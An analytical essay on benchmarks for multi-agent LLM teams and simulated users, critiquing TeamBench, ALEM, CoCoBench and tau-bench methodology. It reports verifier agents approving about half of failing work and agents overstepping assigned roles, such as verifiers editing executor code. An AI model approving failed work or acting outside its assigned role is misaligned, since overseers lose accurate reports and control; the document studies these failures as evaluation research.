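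Copies of a model tend to fail on the same problems, so the actual gain is smaller than these figures. Evaluators should therefore measure the baseline rather than calculate it, by giving a single agent as many tokens as the whole team used and letting it use them for longer reasoning or repeated attempts. They could also match time instead of tokens, since a team that works in parallel may use three times as many tokens but finish sooner.

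Comparing a team with a single agent shows whether the team was worth its cost, but not whether its agents coordinated. Three agents may coordinate well on a task that one agent could do more cheaply. The comparison also doesn't apply to tasks that require separate agents, such as a negotiation in which the buyer and seller each have a private price limit.

The single agent also has to be tested on the same tasks as the team. An observational study of MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, identified 164 collaborations, and their results were worse than the study's single-agent baseline. But the researchers did not decide which agents worked together or on what. If agents mostly collaborate on hard problems, collaborations will look worse than solo work even when the help is useful. Matching the problems on their visible features can reduce this bias but not rule it out. The count also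 depends on what the researchers recognised as a collaboration. The study is therefore weak evidence that working together made the results worse, and a controlled experiment would be much more informative.

### Separating roles with permissions

Most team benchmarks assign roles only in the prompt, so a reviewer can still rewrite the code. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) enforces roles with operating-system permissions. The planner reads the full requirements but can't run commands or edit files. The executor does the work but sees only a short brief. The verifier reads the requirements, the finished files and the executor's test logs, then approves or rejects the result. It can't edit the work or run its own tests.

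The benchmark has 851 task templates, most of them from software engineering. A fixed script checks the result and gives a partial score from 0 to 1, and a run passes only if every check does. Kim and colleagues compared five conditions:

| Condition | Reads the full requirements | Does the work | Approves the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | Single agent | Single agent | Single agent |
| Restricted | Nobody | Single agent | Nobody |
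| Full team | Planner and verifier | Executor | Verifier |
| No planner | Verifier | Executor | Verifier |
| No verifier | Planner | Executor | Nobody |

The restricted condition shows how much a single agent loses when it can't read the requirements. The Teamwork Necessity Index is the fraction of this loss that the team recovers:

TNI = (S_team − S_restricted) / max(0.05, S_solo − S_restricted)

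where S is the score in each condition. If the solo agent scores 0.60, the restricted agent 0.30 and the team 0.45, the index is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. The team has recovered half of what the missing requirements cost. The 0.05 keeps the index from exploding when the solo and restricted scores are almost equal, and Kim and colleagues leave such tasks out of their summaries.

A high index does not show how the team recovered the loss. In one task, a software project has three possible file layouts, and only the requirements specify the right one. The restricted agent scored 0.10, the solo agent 0.45 and the team 1.00. By the formula, the index is 0.90/0.35 = 2.57, although the paper gives 2.00. The planner did pass on the right layout, and the restricted agent had guessed the wrong one. But the solo agent also had this information, and it scored lower than the team because it spent most of its turns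 on the wrong part of the project. The team's verifier rejected two attempts before the final one, so the team's lead over the solo agent may come partly from having more attempts.

The five conditions control what the agents can see and do, but not how much compute they use. Kim and colleagues also tested two solo agents with extra planning on 28 tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash. One made a detailed plan first, and the other studied the requirements in one pass and did the task in a second. They scored 0.640 and 0.698, compared with 0.704 for the ordinary solo agent and 0.754 for the team. This suggests that the team's lead did not come simply from extra planning. However, neither variant is a full equal-compute baseline, because neither made several complete attempts and kept the best.

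Kim and colleagues also checked more directly whether information reached the executor. Across 792 runs on 15 tasks, 79% of the key terms in the requirements appeared in the planner's messages, but only 24% appeared in the executor's commands and their output. The executor may have followed some instructions without repeating their wording, so 24% is a lower bound. Even so, much of what the planner passed on may not have affected the work.

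### Did the tasks need a team?

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest team pass rate on TeamBench's 90-task leaderboard, at 37.8%. It passed 35.6% as a solo agent and 33.3% without the full requirements, so the information that was supposed to make teamwork necessary made little difference to its pass rate. The choice of tasks may explain this. Kim and colleagues wrote 161 of the 851 templates so that essential constraints appear only in the requirements. Another 650 come from GitHub bug reports, which they acknowledge often give a single agent enough information to work from.

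The models with the largest gains from teamwork raise a bigger problem.

| Model | Solo | Restricted | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-5.4 scored 15.6 percentage points higher as a team than alone. A single GPT-5.4 agent that could not read the full requirements did better still, so the improvement can't have depended on teamwork. Only Gemini 3 Flash did better as a team than in either single-agent condition.

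Six of the 13 models on the leaderboard passed more tasks without the requirements than with them. The requirements themselves seem unlikely to lower scores so much, so the solo condition may handicap some models in another way. Kim and colleagues already correct for one such handicap, the failure of several models to write the file that formally closes a run. Until someone finds the cause, the solo scores of these models are a poor baseline. The index is also uninformative for them, because on average they lost nothing without the requirements and so a team has no loss to recover.

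### Do teams help where single agents are weak?

Kim and colleagues ran 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role. The team's average partial score was 0.5 points out of 100 higher than the solo agent's, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also divided the tasks into five equal groups by solo score. The team was 15.7 points ahead in the group where the solo agent scored lowest, 8.8 points ahead in the next group, and between 6.8 and 10.1 points behind in each of the other three.

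Kim and colleagues conclude that a team helps when a single agent can't get started and otherwise gets in the way. In one of their examples, the executor had a promising fix for a bug in Django, a web framework. The verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor overcorrected and broke a test that had passed. The team scored 0.25 with the verifier and 0.33 without it.

This mechanism is plausible, but some of the pattern would appear even if teams never helped or hurt, because the solo score is used both to group the tasks and as the baseline for the team. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the solo agent and the team each score 0 or 1 on every task by coin toss. The team will average 0.5 in both groups, so it will seem to help by 0.5 points on tasks where the solo agent scored 0 and to hurt by the same amount where the solo agent scored 1. Statisticians call this regression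 to the mean.

Real results are less random than that, but outcomes on the same TeamBench task often changed from one seed to another. Evaluators can correct for this by running the solo agent twice, using one run to sort the tasks and the other to compare with the team. Without this check, it is unclear how much of the 15.7-point gain is real.

The same problem affects another argument by Kim and colleagues. They doubt that teams help mainly by passing on the requirements, because teams tended to gain less on tasks where the requirements mattered more (a correlation of −0.45). They measured how much the requirements mattered as the solo score minus the restricted score, and the team's gain as the team score minus the solo score. A lucky solo run therefore makes the requirements seem more important and the team's gain smaller, which pushes the correlation below zero whatever the planner does.

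### What changes when the harness enforces the roles?

Kim and colleagues planned 450 runs on 25 tasks, with models from three companies, to test whether permissions matter. Some teams had their roles only in the prompt and shared their tools and message history. Others had separate permissions and histories. The teams with prompt-only roles passed 42.7% of their runs, and the teams with separate permissions passed 40.5%. The confidence intervals are wide, so the true difference could be several points in either direction.

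The teams' behaviour differed much more than their pass rates did. Verifiers tried to do the executor's job by editing its code 256 times in the prompted teams and 72 times in the enforced ones. The two kinds of team would still look equivalent on a leaderboard of pass rates.

However, role violations were about as common overall, with an automatic check flagging 6.4% of turns in the prompted teams and 6.2% in the enforced ones. Verifiers in the enforced teams tried to edit code less often, but executors did more of the planning, with 416 such events compared with 261 in the prompted teams. Enforcement seems to have changed which roles the agents overstepped more than how often they did so. It is also unclear whether the permissions or the separate histories caused the change. A third set of teams, with enforced permissions and a shared history, should have settled this, but a usage limit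 on one model removed 48 of its 150 runs.

### Verifiers that approve failing work

TeamBench's clearest result is that the verifiers often approved failed work. Kim and colleagues tried all 27 ways of assigning three models to the three roles, which gave 2,025 runs. In 1,083 of these, the verifier gave a verdict that they could compare with the grader's. The verifiers approved 384 of the 778 results that had failed (49.4%), but rejected only 20 of the 305 that had passed.

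The other 942 runs had no valid verdict, often because of a timeout or a software error. Counting them all as failing work that the verifier did not approve lowers the rate of false approvals to 384/1,720, or 22.3%. This lower rate is closer to how often bad work got through the whole system, but the higher one is a better estimate of how well the verifiers judged when they gave a verdict.

The 49.4% is also an average over models with very different rates. GPT-5.4 Mini approved 36% of failing work, Claude Haiku 4.5 60% and Gemini 3 Flash 77%. GPT-5.4 Mini gave about half of the verdicts, so its low rate pulled the average down. These are small or fast models, and a stronger verifier with permission to run tests might do much better.

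In the 155-task comparison, removing the verifier raised the team's average score by 5.5 points, while adding the planner raised it by 2.4. A developer who saw only the full team's score could not have known that the verifier was lowering it.

Kim and colleagues contrast the models with people who worked in the same roles and rarely named missed verification as a cause of failure. Their answers are weak evidence that people verify better, because a verifier who overlooks a mistake doesn't know about it. In 11 sessions with three-person teams, the verifier always approved the work, but none of it passed every check when the researchers graded it later. Some of the work may have been correct, because the later grading could not fully reproduce one of the tests. The median partial score was 0.83, so the verifiers were mostly approving work that was nearly finished.

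These false approvals could also affect benchmarks that use a language model to measure teamwork. MultiAgentBench places agents in six interactive scenarios and connects them in a star, chain, tree or general network. A language model decides which milestones the team has reached, and the benchmark reports a task score and a coordination score. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge that approves failing work would give teams too much credit. They don't show that this happens in MultiAgentBench, whose judge has a different job from a TeamBench verifier.

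MultiAgentBench assigns roles by prompt, so one agent may reach a milestone while the others contribute nothing. Even a perfect judge would not solve this problem. To attribute the milestone to teamwork, an evaluator would have to remove an agent or a communication channel and see whether the score falls.

### ALEM: separate points for coordination

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) gives coordination its own score. Its benchmark, ALEM, is a survival game in which three agents explore, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Each agent sees only its surroundings and can send messages to the others. An episode lasts up to 10,000 steps.

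Some targets require agents to work together. In a synchronous task, two or three agents must act on the same rock, tree or monster in the same step. In a handover, one agent starts the job and another must finish it within a few steps. The game sets these requirements anew in each episode, so a team can't memorise which targets need coordination or how many agents each one needs.

Achievements in the ordinary game are worth up to 217 points, and those that involve coordination up to 159. An achievement counts once per episode, whichever agent reaches it. ALEM reports a percentage for each category and one for the total, which for GPT-5.4 on the hard setting is

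(217 × 11.8% + 159 × 4.2%) / 376 = 8.6%

Raising the difficulty setting, α, makes coordination harder without changing the map or the number of opportunities. At the easy setting (α = 0.3), agents have roughly 9 to 17 steps to complete a handover and succeed at jobs outside their specialty 70% of the time. At the hard setting (α = 0.9), they have 3 to 6 steps and succeed at those jobs 10% of the time, and more of the targets need all three agents.

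Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models, each in a team of three copies. They compared these teams with agents they had trained in the game by reinforcement learning and with a team of three people. The table shows results on the hard setting.

| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
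| Average of the 13 models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Trained agents, after a billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Three people, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score but less than half the coordination score of Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model. Gemma scored higher on coordination even though the game software could read only about 62% of its actions. GPT-5.4 still ranks second of the 13 models on total score, so the total doesn't show its weak coordination.

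GPT-5.4 may still be able to coordinate. The prompt told the agents to collect as many achievements as possible and stay alive, and a team that goes after ordinary achievements is following that instruction. The coordination score therefore depends on what the agents chose to attempt as well as how well they did it. GPT-5.4's agents also gave each other resources more often than any other model's (48.9 times per evaluation, versus 29.3 for Gemini), so they were not ignoring one another.

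The human results are only a rough reference, because the players were three of the benchmark's authors. They played one session on the easy setting and one on the hard setting, and stopped the hard session after 455 steps, while Gemini's episodes averaged about 1,100. People and Gemini had similar coordination scores but differed more in their base scores, so coordination was not obviously the best model's main weakness.

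Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 date from early 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The later GPT-6 Astra scored almost as well in cross-play as in self-play in Chirra and colleagues' Overcooked tests, although Overcooked is a much simpler game.

### Does ALEM's coordination score measure coordination?

The best evidence that the coordination score measures more than general skill at the game comes from removing the agents' messages. On the hard setting, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% without messages, while its base score fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Gemma 4 31B's coordination score fell from 8.8% to 3.8%, and its base score rose slightly. If both scores measured only general skill, they should have fallen together.

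The messages support this interpretation. In one, a Gemini agent identifies a tree that needs three agents, tells each teammate which side to stand on and proposes that they act once everyone is ready. A language model classified 35.7% of Gemini's sampled messages as coordinating the timing of actions, compared with 21.7% of Gemma's.

The difficulty setting provides weaker support. The trained agents' total score fell from 21.4% on easy to 15.3% on hard, as expected if coordination became harder, but the language models averaged 6.1%, 6.1% and 6.2% on easy, medium and hard. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most models coordinate too rarely for the stricter rules to matter. If so, ALEM can show that these models are weak, but not how they would respond to harder coordination problems.

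Tessera and colleagues also compared the team with a single agent. Gemma 4 31B earned 12.8% of the base reward when it played alone, 11.4% with teammates, 10.1% when the agents also had specialties, and 7.3% in the full game. They take the 43% drop between playing alone and the full game as a sign that teamwork adds difficulty beyond that of the game itself.

Another of their experiments suggests that part of the drop is a change of priorities. When the agents knew the rules of the basic game but had no coordination rules or hints, they earned 10.1% of the base reward and 0.7% of the coordination reward. With the coordination rules and hints, they earned 7.3% and 8.8%, and their total score rose from 6.1% to 8.0%. The agents seem to have given up some ordinary achievements to work together, so a lower base score doesn't always mean that a team has failed.

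Mixed teams produced a similar trade-off. Tessera and colleagues tested six teams of different models and compared each team's scores with the average its members achieved when each model was teamed with copies of itself. All six mixed teams had lower coordination scores, by 3.3 percentage points on average, while five had higher base scores. Coordination scores also depended on which model played which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% after all three agents changed roles.

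### Why are the scores so much higher on CoCoBench?

GPT-5.6 Sol completed 84.8% of the tasks in CoCoBench, another test of coordination, in which two to four simulated robots do household chores. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoBench*, designed 897 tasks around four problems:

- **Task allocation:** the robots divide up independent jobs, such as putting away different groceries.
- **Sequential ordering:** they must do things in the right order, for example by closing a cabinet only after everything is inside.
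- **Mutual exclusion:** they share something that only one can use at a time, such as a knife.
- **Handoff:** one robot leaves objects on a table or plate, and another takes them to their destination.

In the main test, a single model receives every robot's observations and chooses one action for one robot at a time. It has to make a sensible joint plan, but it never has to guess what a teammate knows or agree on anything with another agent. The 84.8% therefore does not show that models had learned to coordinate by the time GPT-5.6 Sol appeared.

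Chen and colleagues also ran versions in which a separate instance of the model controls each robot. On 240 tasks, four models averaged 48.0% with the central planner, 39.6% with separate agents that could send messages, and 36.7% with separate agents that could not. These results suggest that a score from the central planner overstates how well separate agents would do, but because they are averages, they don't give a corrected figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

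The remaining differences from ALEM are mostly in the tasks and the scoring.

| | ALEM | CoCoBench, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Three agents, each with its own view | One planner with every robot's view |
| Typical action | Move one square | Find the potato |
| Length | Up to 10,000 steps | About 18 actions for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Information about progress | Achievements so far | Which parts of the goal are complete |
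| Score | Share of all available reward | Share of tasks fully completed |

CoCoBench's menu contains only actions relevant to the task, and choosing to find an object takes the robot straight to it. The models did no worse without camera images (42.3%) than with them (40.6%), because the text already contained the information they needed. ALEM's agents, by contrast, have to navigate, survive and decide which goals to pursue.

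Percentage scores also mean different things on the two benchmarks. CoCoBench keeps only tasks that a reference plan can complete, so 100% is possible in principle. ALEM divides a team's reward by the total for every achievement in the game, including those on levels that most teams never reach. Even a scripted team that could see the whole map and every hidden requirement earned 31.1% on the easy setting and 11.4% on the hard one. A score of 15% on ALEM therefore does not mean that a model failed 85% of the coordination problems it met.

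### Finishing the chores and dividing them well

CoCoBench gives each episode a second score for how well the robots coordinated. For task allocation, it is

C = min(1, M*/M)

where M is the time the team took and M* is the time in the reference plan. If two robots could finish in 6 rounds but take 12 because one of them does everything, the team completes the task but scores only 0.5 for coordination. The other three scores penalise actions in the wrong order, collisions over a shared tool, and waiting at an empty handoff point or overfilling it.

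A model's task completion rate can be higher or lower than its rate of following the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 63.1% of the tasks but produced a legal plan in only 47.2%, so it broke a rule about how to coordinate in some of the tasks it completed. Claude Opus 4.8 produced legal plans in 96.3% of the tasks but completed 78.5%, so it failed some tasks despite having a legal plan.

Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, completed 95.0% of the task-allocation tasks, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen also had the best coordination score on these tasks, but it completed at most 5% of the tasks in every other category. Qwen is unlikely to be the best at dividing up work, so success on task allocation may depend on something else, such as how a model uses its limited number of steps.

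Chen and colleagues argue that the four coordination scores measure distinct abilities, because the scores are almost uncorrelated (between −0.10 and 0.16) across GPT-5.6 Sol's episodes. But this model averaged 0.96 or more on three of the four kinds of task, so the narrow range of scores alone could explain the low correlations. A better test would be whether the four scores rank many models differently, as with the game families in SocialGym. The published results show some such differences, although many of them come from the odd results for task allocation.

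Messages also seem to matter less in CoCoBench than in ALEM. In CoCoBench, they raised the success rate of separate agents by only 2.9 percentage points, whereas in ALEM, Gemini's coordination score was more than three times as high with messages as without. One likely reason is that every robot in CoCoBench can see which parts of the goal are complete, so it has less need to ask its teammates what they have done.

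## Can simulated users stand in for people?

In the team benchmarks, language models play every role because the tests measure how models work together. In a customer-service test, a model plays the customer, so the score is useful only if the agent would do about as well with real customers.

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has tools for reading and changing a company's database, and a written policy that limits what it may do for customers. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, the customer wants to exchange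 only the thermostat. The agent has to learn all this by talking to the customer.

When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the one final state that counts as correct. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer was supposed to receive. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

The grader does not check what the customer said. If the customer forgets to mention the backlight and the agent orders a keyboard without one, the agent scores 0 although it did what the customer asked. The simulated user can therefore change the score even when the agent makes no mistakes.

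### 451 people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had both people and language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three people from separate groups completed each task, for 495 conversations in all, and answered a survey about the agent afterwards. Then 31 language models played the customer. The agent in the main comparison was always GPT-5.2.

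The researchers summarise the results in the User-Sim Index, the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100. The last column of the table shows how closely one group of people matched the others, a realistic ceiling for a simulator.

| Part of the index | What it compares | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 45.1 | 87.4 |
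| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | Signs of doubt or certainty, questions, pushback | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Success rates | How often the agent succeeds | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | Answers to the survey | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average of the six | **76.0** | **92.7** |

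The first four parts compare habits such as politeness. If M is the rate of a habit for the simulator and H is the rate for people, the score for that habit is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

If 80% of a simulator's turns are polite and 40% of people's are, the score is 100 × 2 × 40/120 = 66.7. A habit that appears in 2% of simulated turns and 1% of human turns also scores 66.7, so a rare habit can affect the index as much as a common one.

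For success rates, the researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty. They measure the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people in each band, then average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of tasks. DeepSeek's average gap was 0.119, which gives a score of 88.1. For ratings, a language model answers the survey about the same conversations, and its score falls as its answers differ more from people's.

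The average combines measures that matter for different purposes. Communication style accounts for 42% of the gap between DeepSeek and people, and success rates for only 4%. But an evaluator who wants to know whether τ-bench scores carry over to people cares mainly about success rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash's index was only 61.9, yet its average gap in success rates was 0.086, smaller than DeepSeek's and almost as small as the gap between groups of people (0.081).

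### How simulated customers differ

People were much terser than the simulators. They used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 49.0%. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns and the person in eight.

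Simulators also tended to give more information at the start and to work around the agent's mistakes. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns. People did so in 8.4% of turns and were more likely to complain. The evidence on reactions to mistakes is rough because Zhou, Sun and colleagues counted certain words and phrases in every turn, whether or not the agent had just made an error.

More capable models did not generally simulate customers more realistically. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The GPT models were the exception, as the stronger ones tended to score higher.

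The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. The sampling error on 495 conversations is about ±4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 14-point gap, even though 77.8% is the highest of many results. The agent did worse with the four simulators trained specifically to imitate users or people than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to those models' trouble following complex instructions, which fits their low scores on the index.

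### What the customers thought

The automatic score was only weakly related to the customers' own verdicts. In 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, customers said the agent had succeeded, and in 33% of those that scored 1, they said it had failed or only partly succeeded.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that the automatic score misses most of what customers care about. This seems right, but the disagreement doesn't show that the score is wrong about whether the agent completed the task. Customers can't see the database, so they may be satisfied with an exchange that the agent entered incorrectly. Some of the 33% are probably correct refusals, because 81% of the conversations that people described as blocked by company policy scored 1. Bodhwani and colleagues similarly found that satisfaction was almost unrelated to success.

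Having a language model answer the survey does not solve the problem. One survey question was whether the agent seemed human, with the options "no", "partially" and "yes". GPT-5.1's answers averaged 1.11 steps higher than people's, more than half the scale. It was also more likely than people to say it would use the agent again, but slightly less likely to say the agent had completed the task.

### Different simulators and different people

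Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's success rate. They ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four simulators, always with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's average success rate was 67.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone comparing two agents tested with different simulators could easily mistake a gap of 8.9 points for a difference between the agents. The reason for the gap is unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be better at playing the customer, or it may have seen the tasks in training.

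They then tested GPT-4o with about 340 people in nine groups. Six groups were American, split by age and dialect: three of White participants who mostly used Standard American English, and three of Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The other three groups were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each group had about 40 people, except the oldest AAVE group, which had 22.

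Each person did four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, the researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then took three tasks at each of the six levels of success, from zero successful runs to five. This selection fixes the simulated success rate on the set at 50%. The mismatch in the table is the gap between the agent's success rate with people and with the simulator, averaged across the six levels.

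| Participants | Age | Agent's success rate | Mismatch with simulator (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, AAVE | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for Standard American English speakers and 39.4% for AAVE speakers. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But the two groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study can't show that the way people wrote caused the gap. The differences between countries were not significant.

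The simulator matched speakers of Standard American English best. This partly reflects the differences in success rates, because the simulated rate is 50% for every group and so tends to fit groups with which the agent succeeds about half the time. Success rates don't fully explain the match, though, since the agent did better with Indian participants than with Kenyan ones, but the simulator matched the Indian participants less closely.

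Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulators make the hardest tasks look too hard. On the three tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with Americans. Some of this gap is probably regression to the mean, as in TeamBench, because the study used the same five runs to sort the tasks by difficulty and to calculate the simulated success rates. When the researchers reran the simulator with instructions to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. Either the prompt has a large effect on difficulty or five runs are too few to measure difficulty reliably.

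### Participants with a script are not customers

The people in both studies were research participants following instructions, so unlike real customers, they could misread what they were supposed to want. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They judged the customer alone to be at fault in 62.2% of the failed conversations with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. If many of the human errors came from misreading the instructions, the agent might do better with real customers than it did in the study.

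The human success rates may also be too high. A participant loses nothing if the refund doesn't arrive, while a real customer may be angry or in a hurry. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which people played the role badly or filled in the survey carelessly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. This filter may have removed some of the more awkward customers, the kind that simulators fail to imitate. It is therefore hard to say whether the human success rates are too low or too high.

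Some τ-bench tasks are faulty, which affects the success rates themselves more than the comparison, since people and simulators did the same tasks.

A more important limit is that people in each study talked to only one agent, so neither study can show whether simulated users change how agents rank. If simulated customers raised every agent's success rate by 14 points, the scores would be badly inflated, but the ranking would be correct and a developer could still use it to choose between agents. The ranking could be wrong if simulators helped some agents more than others, for instance by hiding the weakness of an agent that never asks for missing details.

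### Can better prompts or training close the gap?

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person can make it a worse match for people overall. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration on 50 tasks. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. However, expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the average gap in success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

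Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the mismatch for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points but increased it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Giving the simulator an Indian name and city reduced the mismatch for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and city increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6.

Other researchers have built deliberately difficult simulated users. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) cites examples that are insistent, emotionally manipulative or malicious. These help find an agent's weaknesses, but its success rate with them is no better an estimate of how it would do with ordinary customers unless the mix of simulated users matches real life.

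Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, tried to learn realistic behaviour from a mixture of about 170,000 conversations. Their method, CUE, turns a recorded conversation into a list of numbers representing how the person behaved, then turns those numbers into written instructions for a simulator. The simulator also receives eight examples from similar conversations. They tested CUE on 483 of the human conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had collected, in which the agent's success rate was 61%.

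The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the success rate with each simulator and the success rate with human users. PPol searches for persona prompts that make a simulator's behaviour look human, and RealUserSim writes a persona from a real conversation.

| Model playing the customer | Ordinary prompt | PPol | RealUserSim | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 45 | 43 | 35 |
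| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 22 | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 34 | 32 | 12 |

CUE clearly improved on the ordinary prompt with only one of the three models, and it made Llama worse. The other two methods did worse than the ordinary prompt every time.

PPol's results show that realistic conversation is not enough for a simulator to stand in for people. With Gemini, PPol had by far the best score for human-like behaviour, at 0.89 compared with 0.57 for CUE. Its developers had tuned it on the same list of behaviours that the score uses, which gave it an advantage. But an LLM judge also found its conversations much harder to tell from human ones than those from the ordinary prompt. Its success rate was still 34 points off. A persona can make a simulator sound like a person and also make it abandon its goal, or cooperate too much or too little.

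A simulator may match people's average success rate but fail in different conversations from the ones where people fail. When CUE imitated particular people, its best score for reproducing which of their conversations succeeded was 0.62, where 1 is perfect and a coin toss would get about 0.49. CUE had already processed each person's complete conversation before imitating it, and reproducing known behaviour should be easier than predicting new behaviour.

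### Do measures of quality notice a bad simulator?

A developer choosing a user simulator needs a measure that drops when the simulator is bad. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) tested several such measures on deliberately flawed simulators. The study used real sessions in which people worked with agents to make things such as web apps and games. A language model replayed each person's part with a new agent, once normally and once with a defect planted in the simulator.

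One of the ten defects made the simulated user favour a particular agent and excuse its errors. Others made the user approve broken work, pursue a different goal, drop requirements, stop too early or switch language. The researchers counted a set of measures as detecting a defect if the defective replays scored reliably lower on at least one measure in the set.

| Set of measures | Defects detected, out of 10 |
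|---|---|
| Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own | 10 |
| SimulatorArena | 6 |
| SWE-Together | 6 |
| VISTA | 5 |
| Behavioural part of the User-Sim Index | 0 |

None of the four older sets detected favouritism, a serious gap because a biased user can change which agent wins. Some scores also moved in the wrong direction. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) measures realism by having an LLM judge check whether each message fits the simulated user's profile, goal and knowledge. Users who approved broken work scored higher on these checks. When every user in a group had this defect, VISTA's best score ranked the group without it higher in only about 1% of comparisons.

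The count of 10 to 0 exaggerates the difference between the new measures and the User-Sim Index, partly because a set of many measures has more chances to detect a defect than a single index. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also chose the defects, and they tested the index on building projects, although its makers had warned that their findings might not extend beyond customer service. Even so, an index that doesn't fall when users change their goals is weak evidence that a simulator is good at this kind of work.

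The new measures have weaknesses too. Those that compare whole groups of users failed to detect simulated users who stopped too early. The normal simulator talked for longer than real people, so cutting its conversations short made the statistics look more realistic. The measures are also poor at identifying individual bad conversations. With the threshold set so that only 5% of defective replays passed, the best score for this task passed only 10% of the sound ones.

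### Do simulated results predict real ones?

The same study includes the most direct test of whether simulated users rank agents correctly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents by the reactions of real users, using about 1,000 sessions per agent, and then by the reactions of simulated users. The simulator from SimulatorArena came closest to the real users' ranking, putting 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.67). A simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 matched the order of 26 pairs (0.44), although it behaved more like real users.

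A developer could learn a fair amount from either ranking, but both would sometimes favour the wrong agent. With only nine agents, the difference between 30 and 26 pairs may be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the reactions of both real and simulated users, so any consistent errors it made could also have raised the agreement.

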